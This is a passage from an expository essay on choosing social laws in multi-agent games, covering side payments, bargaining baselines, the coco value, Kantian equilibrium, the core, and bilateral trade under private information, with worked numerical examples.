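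A game may have several rational laws, and a rational law need not be the best one. If two agents each get 1 for choosing the same action and −1 for choosing different ones, a law prescribing either action is rational. Fitoussi and Tennenholtz (2000), in *Choosing social laws for multi-agent systems*, suggest picking the law that restricts agents least or is simplest to follow. For example, robots on a circular track never collide if all of them must keep moving clockwise, but that law may forbid many harmless movements. These criteria are sensible for an engineer, but they don't tell us how to choose between laws that favor different agents, such as B and C in the running example.

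Shoham and Tennenholtz consider only symmetric games, so one number describes every agent's position. In the running example, each agent needs its own number because law A helps agent 1 and hurts agent 2.

The choice of measure can matter even in a symmetric game. In the game of chicken, suppose the payoffs are (6, 6) if both drivers swerve, (7, 2) if only the second does, and (0, 0) if they crash. A driver can guarantee 2 by swerving, so a law that makes both swerve gives each driver 4 more than the maximin value. But if everyone knows that driver 1 never swerves, the no-law payoffs are 7 and 2, and the law would reduce driver 1's payoff from 7 to 6.

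### Drawing lots for roles

If a game is symmetric and the agents have equal no-law payoffs, they can always make the efficient joint strategy acceptable by drawing lots. Let S be the highest total payoff, n the number of agents and d each agent's no-law payoff, and assume that nd ≤ S.

1. Take a joint strategy with total S. It may give the agents different roles with different payoffs.
2. Because the game is symmetric, the agents can swap roles without changing what each role pays.
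3. If they assign the roles by a fair lot, each agent has a chance of 1/n of getting each role, and so expects S/n.
4. Since nd is at most S, S/n is at least d.

It is usually safe to assume that the no-law payoffs add up to no more than the highest total available. This is true if they result from something the agents would actually do. It is also true if they are maximin values, because if all the agents played their maximin strategies at once, each would get at least its maximin value. The assumption can fail when the no-law payoffs are only what each agent hopes to get, as when two countries each expect to win a war.

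Suppose a soldier who flees while the other stays gets 5 instead of 3. The total is now highest, at 5, when one soldier flees and the other stays and dies. Neither would volunteer to stay, but if they toss a coin for the roles, each has an expected utility of 2.5. That is better than the 2 each gets if both stay or the 1 each gets if both flee. The soldier who loses the toss still ends up with 0, so the law must still bind him after the toss.

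The lot does not have to be fair for both soldiers to gain. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on game theory and ethics keeps the original payoffs and has the soldiers roll two dice, with the first soldier fleeing on a total of 6 or less. He expects 1.25 and the other expects 1.75, so both do better than 1. The entry also gives 2 as each soldier's expected payoff from a fair coin, but its payoffs give 1.5, which is less than each would get if both stayed.

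The proof uses a total but doesn't require comparing one agent's payoffs with another's. S/n is the average of a single agent's own payoffs across the roles, and each agent would choose the joint strategy that maximizes this average. The agents are in much the same position as Harsanyi's impartial observer, except that they actually face equal chances and have the same payoffs.

### Side payments

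In an asymmetric game, the agents may be unable to swap roles, or the total may fall when they do. They can still share the gains if utility is transferable, meaning that they can pass it to one another at a rate of one for one, usually through money. Let dᵢ be agent i's no-law payoff and D the sum of all the no-law payoffs. The agents adopt the joint strategy with total S, then make payments so that agent i ends up with

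dᵢ + (S − D)/n.

These amounts add up to D + (S − D) = S, the total available to the agents. If D is at most S, nobody gets less than their no-law payoff. If D is greater than S, no set of payments can achieve this, because the agents would need more than S between them.

In the running example, S is 10 and D is 2, so the agents have a gain of 8 to share and each gets 1 + 4 = 5. They adopt A, and agent 1 pays agent 2 five units. Both do better than under C, which gives them 4 each. For any division of the 9 from B or the 8 from C, some division of the 10 from A is better for both. Agents who can pay each other therefore have a reason to choose the highest total even if none of them thinks that totals measure what is good. The split need not be equal, since any payment from 1 to 9 leaves both at least as well off as under D.

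Endriss and colleagues prove a version of this for trades in indivisible goods. They show that payments can make everyone involved in a deal strictly better off if and only if the deal raises total utility. If every agent gains more than it pays, the total gain must exceed the total of the payments, which is zero. If the total rises, each agent can pay its own gain minus an equal share of the rise, which leaves it better off by that share. (An agent whose gain is smaller than the share receives money.) Suppose an item is worth 4 to its holder and 7 to someone else. A sale raises the total by 3, so an equal split gives each of them 1.5 and sets the price at 5.5, though both would accept any price between 4 and 7.

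Agents may have to trade several items at once. In an example from the same paper, agent 1 holds two items that are worth 7 to it as a pair and 8 to agent 2. Agent 1 would lose either 4 or 5 by giving up one item, but agent 2 would gain only 3 from either item alone. They cannot agree on a price for one item, but they can trade the pair for 7.5. If the agents can make deals of any size, every sequence of acceptable deals eventually reaches an allocation with the highest total.

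This result assumes that agents can find the deals and don't spoil them by misstating their values. Endriss, Maudet and colleagues (2003) point out in *On Optimal Outcomes of Negotiations over Resources* that the agents also need enough money. Without money, the paper can guarantee no more than a Pareto-efficient allocation.

Endriss and colleagues suggest that their result makes the sum an appropriate measure of welfare in societies of agents who trade this way. The result shows that the total rises whenever such agents make a deal, but how well off each agent ends up also depends on what they owned at the start. If the person who values the item at 7 had owned it from the start, they would have kept it, and the other person would have nothing instead of 5.5. The same person ends up with the item in both cases, and the total is the same.

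### What counts as having no law

With two agents and an equal split of the gain, agent 1 ends up with

(S + d₁ − d₂)/2.

If agent 1's no-law payoff in the running example rises from 1 to 5, the gain to share falls from 8 to 4, and the split changes from (5, 5) to (7, 3). Agent 2 gets 2 less, even though what the agents can achieve together and what agent 2 can achieve alone are unchanged. The split therefore depends heavily on the choice of baseline, and several baselines are plausible.

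We can compare them in a game from *Cooperation via Universalization in Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Grillo, 2026). Agent 1 has an income of 1 and agent 2 has an income of 3. Each contributes some of its income to a public good, and each agent's payoff is the total contributed multiplied by the income that agent keeps. The sum of payoffs is highest, at 4, when the contributions add up to 2. The agents don't need side payments here, because they can adjust how much each contributes. If agent 2 contributes 0.1 more and agent 1 contributes 0.1 less, agent 2 loses 0.2 and agent 1 gains 0.2.

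| Baseline | No-law payoffs | After an equal split of the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Status quo, in which nobody has contributed | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Maximin values | 0.25, 2.25 | 1, 3 |
| Nash equilibrium | 1.5, 2.25 | 1.625, 2.375 |
| Best threats | 1, 2 | 1.5, 2.5 |

Each agent's maximin value assumes that the other agent contributes nothing, in which case it does best by contributing half its income. In the Nash equilibrium, agent 2 contributes 1.5 and agent 1 contributes nothing but still benefits from the public good. All four splits have the highest possible total, but agent 1's share ranges from a quarter to a half.

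An agent's maximin value is easy to beat, because it is only what the agent can guarantee itself however the others act. An agent can get more than this under a law and still lose by accepting the law. For example, the split (1, 3) gives agent 1 four times its maximin value but less than the 1.5 it gets in the Nash equilibrium. The status quo is easy to observe, but it may not last, and it includes whatever advantages the agents have already acquired. When a game has only one Nash equilibrium, that equilibrium seems the best baseline for judging whether a law leaves anyone worse off, since it is a forecast of what the agents would do without a law. Grillo also uses this baseline, following a tradition associated with the economist James Buchanan, in which people negotiate a social contract from a state of nature where each pursues their own interest. Chicken has more than one equilibrium,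 so we also need to know what the drivers expect each other to do.

### Threats and the coco value

Agents who expect to negotiate may plan to act differently than they would if no law were possible. In 1953 John Nash proposed a model in which each agent first announces what it will do if the talks fail, and the agents then bargain from the outcome those threats would produce. With side payments, agent 1 wants the difference d₁ − d₂ to be as large as possible, and agent 2 wants it as small as possible. A threat can therefore be worth making even if it would hurt the agent making it, as long as it would hurt the other agent more. In the public good game, agent 2's best threat is to contribute 1 instead of 1.5. Carrying it out would lower agent 2's utility by 0.25 and agent 1's by 0.5, so making the threat moves the split from (1.625, 2.375) to (1.5, 2.5).

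Kalai and Kalai (2011), in *Cooperation in Two Person Games, Revisited*, give a simple formula for the result. They divide each pair of payoffs (a, b) into two parts:

(a, b) = ((a − b)/2, (b − a)/2) + ((a + b)/2, (a + b)/2).

The left-hand part is purely competitive, since whatever one agent gains the other loses, and the right-hand part is purely cooperative, since both agents get the same payoff. An agent's "coco value" (short for "cooperative-competitive") is its maximin value in the competitive game plus the highest payoff in the cooperative game.

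Their example has two hot-dog vendors in a beach town. The airport has 80 customers a day and the beach has 200. Vendor 1 earns $3 per customer and vendor 2 earns $1. If both vendors choose the same place, they split its customers equally.

| | Vendor 2 at the airport | Vendor 2 at the beach |
|---|---|---|
| Vendor 1 at the airport | 120, 40 | 240, 200 |
| Vendor 1 at the beach | 600, 80 | 300, 100 |

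Each vendor earns more at the beach wherever the other goes, so without an agreement both go there and earn 300 and 100. The highest total is 680, with vendor 1 alone at the beach, but vendor 2 would then earn only 80. In the competitive game, vendor 1's payoffs are half the differences between vendor 1's earnings and vendor 2's, which are 40 and 20 in the top row and 260 and 100 in the bottom row. Both vendors choose the beach in this game too, so its value is 100 to vendor 1 and −100 to vendor 2. Adding half of 680 to each gives (440, 240), so vendor 1 takes the beach and pays vendor 2 $160 a day. If they couldn't make payments, they could toss a coin each day for the beach. They would then expect 420 and 140, which is better for both than having no agreement, but the expected total is only 560.

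Kalai and Kalai prove that the coco value is the only value that satisfies five axioms. The agents' values must add up to the highest total. An agent who gets a higher payoff than the other in every outcome must have a higher value. Adding a constant to an agent's payoffs must add the same constant to its value. Adding an option that only mixes existing ones must change nothing. Gaining an option must never lower an agent's value. They defend the last axiom by arguing that an arbiter should reward agents for revealing their options, because revealing them helps to maximise the total.

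That defense works for productive options but not for options that are useful only as threats. Suppose vendor 1 could also follow vendor 2 around giving away free hot dogs, which would leave vendor 1 with 250 and vendor 2 with a loss of 50. This option adds nothing to what they can earn together, and vendor 1 would earn more by going to the beach. Yet it changes the coco value from (440, 240) to (490, 190). If the giveaway instead left vendor 1 with 150 and vendor 2 with a loss of 450, the coco value would be (640, 40). Vendor 2 would then get less than the 100 it earns when each vendor acts in its own interest.

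The coco value can therefore be lower than an agent's payoff in the Nash equilibrium, but it is never lower than the agent's maximin value. To see why, suppose an agent plays its maximin strategy and gets a while the other gets b. Its competitive payoff is (a − b)/2, and half the highest total is at least (a + b)/2, so their sum is at least a. Since a is at least the agent's maximin value, so is the coco value.

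According to *Cooperation in Strategic Games Revisited* (Kalai and Kalai, 2013), all the major theories of two-person bargaining with threats reach this value when side payments are possible. *Cooperative Strategic Games* (Kohlberg and Neyman, 2021) provides axioms for a value that takes account of threats among any number of agents. The agreement between theories is good evidence that the coco value measures bargaining power correctly, at least for agents who can make binding agreements and care only about their expected income. It is weaker evidence that the value is fair. Vendor 2 also has to believe that vendor 1 would carry out a threat that costs vendor 1 money.

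### Rawls and Gauthier on threat advantage

Rawls denied that giving to each according to their "threat advantage" could count as a conception of justice. Otsuka (2025), in *Reciprocity, Justifiability to Each, and the Difference Principle*, quotes a later statement of the same view, that a fair agreement "must eliminate the bargaining advantages that inevitably arise over time" in any society. Rawls includes political power, wealth and natural talent among these advantages.

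The standard example of a threat advantage comes from a 1954 lecture by the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, in which Luke and Matthew must divide a limited good. If they fail to agree, Luke gets 0, his worst possible result, while Matthew gets 1/9, which is not his worst. If Luke gets the whole good, their payoffs are 1 and 2/9, and if Matthew gets it, they are 1/2 and 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Game Theory and Ethics* report that for both to gain equally over their no-agreement payoffs, Luke must get 7/23 of the good and Matthew 16/23. The main entry attributes Matthew's larger share to his threat advantage, but this explains only part of it. If Matthew also got 0 without an agreement, the same rule would still give him 14/23, because he loses more than Luke does when the other gets the whole good.

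David Gauthier, whose *Morals by Agreement* (1986) tries to derive morality from rational bargaining, accepted that some people would enter the bargaining with more than others. To address the worry about threats, he restricted the baseline so that an agent may not count advantages it gained by making others worse off than they would have been without that agent. Suppose the no-law payoffs are (5, 1) because agent 1 stole 2 units from agent 2, and both would otherwise have had 3. Gauthier would have them bargain from (3, 3), so an equal split of the gain gives (5, 5) instead of (7, 3).

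Gauthier's own rule for dividing the gain compares what each agent gets with the most it could have received. With two agents and side payments, that maximum is the whole gain for each agent, so his rule also divides the gain equally, and the correction for theft comes entirely from the baseline.

Gauthier explains why rational people would insist on such a baseline with a story about masters who offer to stop coercing their slaves if the slaves will keep serving them voluntarily. Both sides gain at first, because coercion takes effort from the masters and harms the slaves. But once the coercion stops, the former slaves see no reason to keep serving. An agreement that preserves the results of coercion is therefore likely to fail when the coercion ends.

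This answers only part of Rawls's complaint. If agent 1's higher no-law payoff comes from strength or talent, Gauthier leaves it in the baseline, while Rawls would remove its influence on the agreement. Correcting the baseline can also mean that not everyone supports the law, so a group may have to choose between a law that treats the victim fairly and one that the thief will accept. In the theft example, agent 1 gets 5 with or without the law, so it gains nothing by agreeing. If it had stolen all 3 of agent 2's units, it would have 6 without a law and would refuse the split (5, 5).

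### Kantian equilibrium

Agents can also reach an efficient joint strategy without negotiating. *A theory of cooperation in games with an application to market socialism* (Roemer, 2019) describes agents who each choose the action they would like everyone to take. Roemer calls them Kantian, after Immanuel Kant's principle that we should act only on rules we could want everyone to follow. In the prisoner's dilemma, two such agents both cooperate, because each prefers both cooperating to both defecting. They don't need to care about each other, since each considers only how well it would do itself if everyone acted alike.

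In a "simple Kantian equilibrium", everyone takes the same action, and no agent would prefer that everyone took a different one. Roemer proves that such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient whenever more of the action by others always hurts an agent, as with fishing in a shared lake, or always helps, as with contributions to a public good. In the case of the lake, let E be the amount of fishing that each person would choose for everyone. Suppose some other pattern of fishing were better for one person and worse for nobody, and consider whoever fishes least in it. If everybody else cut back to that person's level, that person would do even better. They would therefore prefer that everyone fish at their level rather than at E, which contradicts the definition of E. (If everyone already fishes equally in the other pattern, whoever gains from it prefers that common level to E, which is the same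 contradiction.)

A simple Kantian equilibrium need not have the highest total payoff. In the version of the soldiers' game where a lone deserter gets 5, Kantian soldiers who must either stay or flee would both stay and get 2 each. If they can randomize independently, each would want both soldiers to use a 3/4 probability of staying, which gives each an expected payoff of 2.125. Drawing lots gives each a higher expected payoff, 2.5, because it ensures that exactly one of them stays.

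Roemer thinks that people act this way when they have reason to trust others, and that many will recycle, for example, only if enough of their neighbors do. He doesn't claim that it is rational to do so among strangers one will never meet again. Someone who trusts the wrong people can end up worse off than if nobody had cooperated. Sloev and Lianos (2026), in *Reference-Point Dependence in Multiplicative Kantian Optimization*, study a Kantian who asks whether it would be better if both agents multiplied their contributions by the same factor. Suppose each unit contributed adds 1 to both agents' payoffs, and contributing x subtracts x²/2 from the contributor's payoff. Two self-interested agents contribute 1 each and get 1.5 each, while two Kantians contribute 2 each and get 2 each. A Kantian paired with a self-interested agent contributes about 1.62 and gets 1.31, while the other agent gets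 2.12.

The Kantian can avoid this by applying the test only to contributions above 1, the self-interested level. The other agent's extra contribution is then 0, and multiplying 0 by any factor leaves it at 0. The Kantian sees that contributing more would only help the other agent, so both contribute 1 and get 1.5. Two Kantians can still get 2 each, but the test also allows them to stay at 1.5, so Sloev and Lianos assume that two Kantians choose the better equilibrium.

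When agents differ, it is less clear what acting alike means. Under Roemer's multiplicative rule, both agents in Grillo's public good game contribute half their income. The payoffs are 1 and 3, which add up to the highest possible total, but agent 1 gets less than the 1.5 it gets in the Nash equilibrium. The same payoffs result from starting at the maximin values and dividing the gain equally, so agent 1's objection to Roemer's rule is in effect an objection to using the maximin values as the baseline.

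Grillo counts strategies as alike if together they give every agent an equal gain over the Nash equilibrium. Each agent then chooses the strategy it would prefer if all the others responded with strategies like its own. Because the gains are equal, the agents agree on which combination is best, and nobody ends up worse off than in the Nash equilibrium. In the example, agent 1 contributes 0.1875 and agent 2 contributes 1.8125, for payoffs of 1.625 and 2.375.

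The method depends on a prior agreement about what counts as alike. Grillo shows that if agents defined likeness by gains in the right ratio, such as two to one, they could reach any efficient outcome that is better for everyone than the Nash equilibrium. Equal gains also have to be measured in a common unit. The poorer agent starts from 1.5 only because the richer one would pay for the public good anyway. Grillo acknowledges that agents are more likely to accept an equal division of the gain if they regard the starting point as fair, and the richer agent may well regard this one as unfair.

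## Why an efficient joint strategy can leave an agent worse off

Agents can always make the joint strategy with the highest total utility acceptable to everyone if they can pay each other, agree about what would happen without a law, and keep to whatever they sign. In practice, at least one of these conditions often fails. That strategy may then leave an agent with less than it would get without a law, or less than it could get from an agreement with only some of the others.

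### No way to pay

In the running example, agent 2 gets 0 under A and 1 under no law. If agent 1 cannot make up the difference, agent 2 will refuse A, and the best single outcome both will accept is B, with a total of 9.

A lottery does slightly better. Suppose a law prescribes A with probability p and B otherwise. Agent 2 expects 3(1 − p), which is at least 1 if p is at most 2/3. At p = 2/3, agent 1 expects about 8.67 and agent 2 expects 1, for a total of about 9.67, the highest of any acceptable mixture. If the agents face the same choice every day, they can get the same averages by following A on two days out of three. But at p = 2/3 agent 2 gains nothing from the law, and it will want to back out whenever the lottery selects A.

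The loss can be much larger. In an example from the online essay *The Geometric Importance of Side Payments*, Alice and Bob divide 100 tokens. Alice can exchange each token for a cent, and Bob can exchange each token for $10 million. If they can only divide the tokens, the standard bargaining rules give them 50 each, so Alice gets 50 cents. If Bob can pay her, he should take all the tokens, which gives them a billion dollars to share.

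Sometimes agents could pay one another, but the rules forbid it. Kaneko and Wooders, in *Utility Theories in Cooperative Games*, describe three voters who choose between x and y by majority. Option x is worth 10 to each of the first two voters and nothing to the third, while y is worth 15 to the third and nothing to the others. The majority prefers x, which also has the higher total. Without payments, the only possible payoffs are (10, 10, 0) and (0, 0, 15). If payments were allowed, the first two voters could each give the third 5, making the payoffs (5, 5, 10).

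Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, built a similar conflict into a traffic simulation for programs that learn by trial and error. An ambulance is stuck behind several cars approaching a merge. It loses 100 points for every time step before it gets through, while each car loses 1. The total score is highest if the cars let the ambulance pass, but doing so lowers their own scores. When the ambulance could sign contracts to transfer points to the cars for staying behind it, the programs reached a much higher total than when each one learned to serve its own interest.

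### Payments that lose value on the way

Even when agents can compensate each other, a transfer may be worth less to the recipient than to the giver. Suppose an action raises agent 1's utility by ten and lowers agent 2's by three, so the total rises by seven. Agent 1 can only offer something that agent 2 has little use for, and each unit of utility that agent 1 gives up yields agent 2 only 0.2. To make up agent 2's loss, agent 1 would have to give up fifteen, which is more than it gains. The two could agree only if each unit given up were worth at least 0.3 to agent 2.

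Payments transfer utility one for one when utility is quasi-linear, which means that it has the form

U(x, m) = u(x) + m,

where x is the outcome and m is the agent's money. Kaneko and Wooders set out what this requires of an agent's preferences. The most demanding condition is that if an agent is indifferent between two options, it must still be indifferent when both come with the same extra sum of money. The amount it would pay to get one outcome instead of another then does not depend on how rich it is. Economists express this by saying that there are no wealth effects. It is a reasonable approximation when the payments are small compared with the agents' incomes.

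The assumption that utilities add up can fail badly for larger payments. Suppose agent 2's utility is the logarithm of its wealth, plus 0.1 if its street is quiet. It will accept a noisy street only if its wealth rises by about 10.5%, which is about $105 if it has $1,000 and about $1,050 if it has $10,000. If a noisy workshop is worth $500 to agent 1, agent 1 can compensate agent 2 in the first case but not in the second. Whether the workshop should open therefore depends on who has the money, so the agents cannot choose the efficient joint strategy first and decide how to divide the gains afterwards.

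Risk aversion also prevents agents from transferring utility one for one. If each agent's utility is the square root of its wealth and both have $100, a payment of $19 lowers the payer's utility from 10 to 9 but raises the recipient's only from 10 to about 10.9. Quasi-linear utility describes choices between gambles only if an agent is indifferent between an even chance of two sums and their average. Kaneko and Wooders defend this assumption for games that people play repeatedly, because someone who can borrow and save will care mainly about their average winnings. Their defense applies to haggling over groceries but not to selling a house, which most people rarely do.

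However, risk aversion alone is less of a problem than wealth effects. In the square-root case, the squares of the agents' utilities still add up to their total wealth, and any division of a small pot of money is worse for both agents than some division of a larger one. They can therefore agree to make the pot as large as possible. Gugl and Leroux (2009), in *Share the Gain, Share the Pain?*, use the term "Almost TU" (almost transferable utility) for cases where each agent's utility can be transformed by some increasing function so that the results add up to a fixed total. They prove that this is exactly the condition under which a broad family of bargaining rules makes all agents gain or all agents lose whenever the group's production possibilities change and the disagreement payoffs stay the same.

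### Compensation that nobody pays

Governments can tax the people who gain from a policy and pay those who lose, but they often don't. A policy passes the Kaldor–Hicks test if the gainers could compensate the losers, even if they don't.

In 1941 the economist Tibor Scitovsky pointed out that the test can also give contradictory results. Suppose that under policy X Ann has two loaves of bread and Bob has one cheese, while under policy Y Ann has one loaf and Bob has two cheeses. Each would rather have one loaf and one cheese than two of the same thing. A move from X to Y passes the test, because Bob could give Ann a cheese. She would then have a loaf and a cheese, which she prefers to two loaves, and he would still have one cheese. But a move back from Y to X also passes, because Ann could give Bob a loaf. He would then have a loaf and a cheese, which he prefers to two cheeses, and she would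 still have one loaf.

Scitovsky proposed that a change should count as an improvement only if it passes the test and the reverse change fails it. This prevents a policy and its reversal from both counting as improvements, but it leaves some pairs of policies unranked. With quasi-linear utility, a change and its reversal cannot both pass the test, because each would have to raise the same total.

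John Hicks defended the test by arguing that if a society adopted every policy that passed, people who lost from one would gain from another, and almost everyone would probably be better off in the end. In the running example, this is true if A alternates with its mirror image, (0, 10), since each agent then averages 5, but not if every policy resembles A.

In *Is Efficiency Biased?*, Liscow argues that many policies do favor the same people. Suppose a city can build parks for $1 million each. The residents of a rich neighborhood would pay $2 million for one, and those of a poor neighborhood would pay $500,000, although a park would add equally to the well-being of both. Only the park in the rich neighborhood passes the test, and it passes even if the residents don't pay for it. Because rich people will pay more for most things, the same happens with clean air, safe roads and other public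 benefits.

There are exceptions. If a factory's smoke reduces the profits of two laundromats by a dollar each, each owner will pay up to a dollar to stop it, however rich they are. Liscow calls policies of this kind neutral and accepts that their gains and losses may even out.

The usual reply, which the legal scholars Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell have developed in most detail, is that governments should choose efficient policies and help the poor through taxes. If courts instead awarded poor accident victims extra damages, this would discourage people from earning more, as a tax does, and would also make drivers take more care than is worthwhile. Liscow does not dispute that taxes may be the better tool, but doubts that legislatures will use them each time a policy hurts the poor. If they don't, the poor stay worse off, and a less efficient policy that treats rich and poor alike may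 be preferable. Much of the disagreement depends on how often governments do offset such losses, which is an empirical question.

### Expectations that cannot all come true

Two friends want to spend the evening together. If they go to a concert their payoffs are 2 and 1, and if they go to a film they are 1 and 2. If they go to different places they both get 0. Suppose each is confident that the other will give in, so each expects 2 without any agreement. Together they expect 4, but the highest total is 3. Tossing a coin to choose between the concert and the film would give them an average of 1.5 each, and no side payment can give both of them 2. Any law will therefore give at least one of them less than they expect, and that friend will reject it.

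If both act on their expectations, one goes to the concert, the other goes to the film, and both get 0. So a law would have left them better off than they actually are, though not better off than they expected to be. The same thing can happen in the game of chicken. In the version in Sun and Robaldo's *Norm Creation in Proposition Control Games*, both drivers get 4 if they both swerve. If only one swerves, he gets 1 and the other gets 5, and if neither does, they both get 0. If each driver counts on the other to swerve, each expects 5, for a total of 10, but the highest possible total is 8.

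Better information may bring expectations closer together. Suppose someone sues for $100,000, each side thinks it has a 70% chance of winning, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. The plaintiff expects to gain $55,000 from a trial and the defendant expects to lose $45,000, so they can't agree on a settlement even though a trial would waste $30,000. If they exchange evidence and both conclude that the odds are even, the plaintiff expects to gain $35,000 and the defendant expects to lose $65,000. Any settlement between these amounts is then better for both than a trial.

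The two friends need a way to choose between equilibria. More information wouldn't help, because they already know everything about their game except which of them will give in. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) suggests setting a default for cases where agents cannot agree, such as an equal division of the gain. This should work if the agents adopt the default before they know which of them it will favor.

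### Groups that can do better on their own

Comparing a law with each agent's no-law payoff ignores what a few agents could earn together. Suppose three agents can earn 300 by working together, any two can earn 240 without the third, and an agent working alone earns nothing. An equal split gives each agent 100, far more than they would earn alone. But two of them could leave and get 120 each. If they do, the third can offer one of them 130 to switch partners and keep 110. The agent left out then earns nothing and can make an offer of their own.

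However the 300 is divided, some pair of agents can gain by leaving. To prevent this, each pair must together receive at least 240. Adding this requirement over the three pairs gives 720 and counts each agent twice. The three agents would therefore need at least 360 in total, but they have only 300.

The core is the set of divisions that no group can improve on by itself. A division of the total is in the core when the members of every group S together get at least v(S), the most that S can earn on its own. In this example the core is empty.

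In the 1960s Olga Bondareva and Lloyd Shapley independently worked out when this happens. Imagine that each agent has one day to divide among the groups it belongs to. A group S can work for any fraction λ(S) of the day, with all its members present, and it earns that fraction of v(S). Each agent's fractions must add up to 1. The core contains at least one division if and only if no such timetable earns more than everyone would by working together all day, or in symbols,

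Σ λ(S) · v(S) ≤ v(N),

where N is the whole group. If each of the three pairs works for half a day, they earn 3 × ½ × 240 = 360, which breaks the condition. The core would not be empty if a pair could earn no more than 200.

The condition is easy to prove necessary. In any division in the core, the members of each group S together get at least v(S). If we multiply both sides by λ(S) and add up over all the groups, each agent's share counts exactly once, because its fractions add up to 1. The shares therefore total v(N), so the timetable cannot earn more than that. Proving the condition sufficient takes a theorem from linear programming.

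Side payments can cause this kind of instability. In the voting example, the first two voters can secure 20 by choosing x, and the third voter can secure 15 with either of them by choosing y. A stable division would need a total of at least 25, half of 20 + 15 + 15, but only 20 is available, so the core is empty. If the first two voters agree on x and keep 10 each, the third can offer one of them 11 to vote for y. Kaneko and Wooders note that if nobody can make payments, x is stable, because it is the first two voters' favorite outcome. A ban on buying votes keeps the option with the highest total stable here, but it also prevents the majority from compensating the third voter.

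The agents can also make leaving costly. With the equal split of 300, each pair gets 40 less than it could earn alone, so no pair will leave if doing so costs it more than 40. When the agents differ, they can choose the division that makes the largest shortfall of any group as small as possible, then the next largest, and so on. This division, called the nucleolus, gives the voters in the voting example 8⅓, 8⅓ and 3⅓. Kaneko and Wooders object that the nucleolus compares one group's shortfall with another's, and so requires comparisons between people that the core avoids. But if leaving has a known cost in money, the agents can use the nucleolus to check whether any division will keep every group from leaving, without claiming that it is fair.

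### Private information

So far the agents have known each other's payoffs. If they don't, each may gain by misstating its own. Suppose a seller owns an object that is worth c to him and v to a buyer. Trading is efficient whenever v is greater than c. But the seller knows only c and the buyer knows only v, so he has a reason to overstate c and she has a reason to understate v.

Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that no bargaining rules can at once lead to trade exactly when v is greater than c, give both traders at least as much on average as they would get by staying out, and work without outside money. They assumed that v and c are independent, that each could lie anywhere in some interval, that the two intervals overlap, and that the traders care only about their expected gain in money.

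The proof covers every possible procedure. If a procedure has an equilibrium, someone could ask the traders for their values, work out what each would have done in that equilibrium, and carry out the result. Neither trader would gain by lying, because that would be the same as acting in the original procedure as if they had a different value, which brings no gain in equilibrium. So the proof only needs to consider rules under which both traders report their values honestly.

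Suppose the buyer's value v and the seller's value c are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. One way to get honest reports is to give each trader the whole gain from the trade. If c is 0.3 and v is 0.8, the buyer pays 0.3, the seller receives 0.8, and an outsider supplies the missing 0.5. Neither trader can gain by lying, because a trader's own report affects whether they trade but not the price that trader faces. The outsider's subsidy always equals the gain from the trade, so it averages 1/6, counting cases where they shouldn't trade as 0. Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no efficient rules acceptable to both traders can work with a smaller average subsidy. The outsider cannot recover the money by charging an entry fee, because a seller who values the object at nearly 1 expects almost no gain from trading and would stay out.

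Without a subsidy, the best that the traders can do is to trade only when v exceeds c by at least 1/4. The average gain is then

∫ d(1 − d) dd, from d = ¼ to d = 1, which equals 9/64,

where d is the difference between v and c. That is about 84% of the 1/6 that fully informed traders would get. They miss 44% of the worthwhile trades, but those are the ones with the least to gain.

A simple procedure achieves this. The buyer and seller each write down a price, and if the buyer's price is at least as high as the seller's, they trade at the average of the two. In one equilibrium, the seller asks for ⅔c + ¼ and the buyer offers ⅔v + 1/12. If c is 0.4 and v is 0.6, the seller asks for about 0.52 and the buyer offers about 0.48, so they don't trade, although both would have gained at a price of 0.5.

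Earlier work by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet had shown that efficient rules can work without a subsidy if nobody can refuse to take part. But a trader who already knows their own value may then expect to do worse than with no trade, so an efficient law can leave someone worse off than having no law. Before learning their values, both traders would expect to gain from such rules if they split the average gain of 1/6, so they might sign a contract that one of them would later regret.

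There are other remedies:

- **A fixed price.** If the traders can only accept or refuse a price of ½, neither has anything to gain by lying. The average gain is 1/8, or three quarters of the maximum. McAfee (2007), in *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms*, shows that the loss is never more than half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value.
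- **More traders.** Gresik and Satterthwaite (1989), in *The Rate at Which a Simple Market Converges to Efficiency*, study how markets become more efficient as more buyers and sellers join. One trader's report then has less effect on the price.
- **Wealth effects.** Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption of quasi-linear utility and suppose that people want the object more when they are richer. Efficient trade is then possible if the traders' utility does not depend too strongly on their private information.

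The theorem can also fail when only a few values are possible. Suppose the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3. If they trade at a price of 2 whenever both are willing, they make every worthwhile trade and no others. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that full efficiency becomes impossible again if the seller's value could also be anything between 1 and 4 and the buyer's anything between 0 and 3, even with a small probability.

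### Laws that nobody enforces

A law with no authority to enforce it works only if each agent wants to obey it when the others do. Sun and Robaldo study such laws in a setting where someone draws a joint strategy at random, using probabilities that everyone knows, and privately tells each agent which action to take. If no agent can gain by disobeying while the others obey, the arrangement is a correlated equilibrium.

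In one version of chicken, a law telling both drivers to swerve gives each of them 4, for the highest total, 8, but either driver could get 5 by going straight while the other swerves. The best law that both will obey picks one of three joint strategies with equal probability: both swerve, only the first swerves, or only the second swerves. A driver told to swerve knows that the other is equally likely to swerve or go straight. He expects (4 + 1)/2 = 2.5 if he obeys and (5 + 0)/2 = 2.5 if he doesn't, so he has no reason to disobey. Before the draw, each driver expects 3⅓, for a total of about 6.67. The instructions have to be private, because a driver who knew that both had been told to swerve would go straight.

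In the prisoner's dilemma this method achieves nothing, because mutual defection is the only law that the agents will obey. To cooperate, they need some form of punishment, which they can supply themselves if they meet repeatedly. Suppose the payoffs are, as before, 1 each for mutual cooperation, −2 each for mutual defection, and 3 for defecting alone, and that both agents cooperate until one defects, then defect forever. If the chance of another meeting is always δ, cooperation yields an expected total of 1/(1 − δ), while defecting now yields 3 − 2δ/(1 − δ). Cooperation is at least as good when δ is 2/5 or more. But mutual defection is still an equilibrium of the repeated game, so the agents also have to trust each other to start by cooperating.

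### Side payments as a strategic weapon

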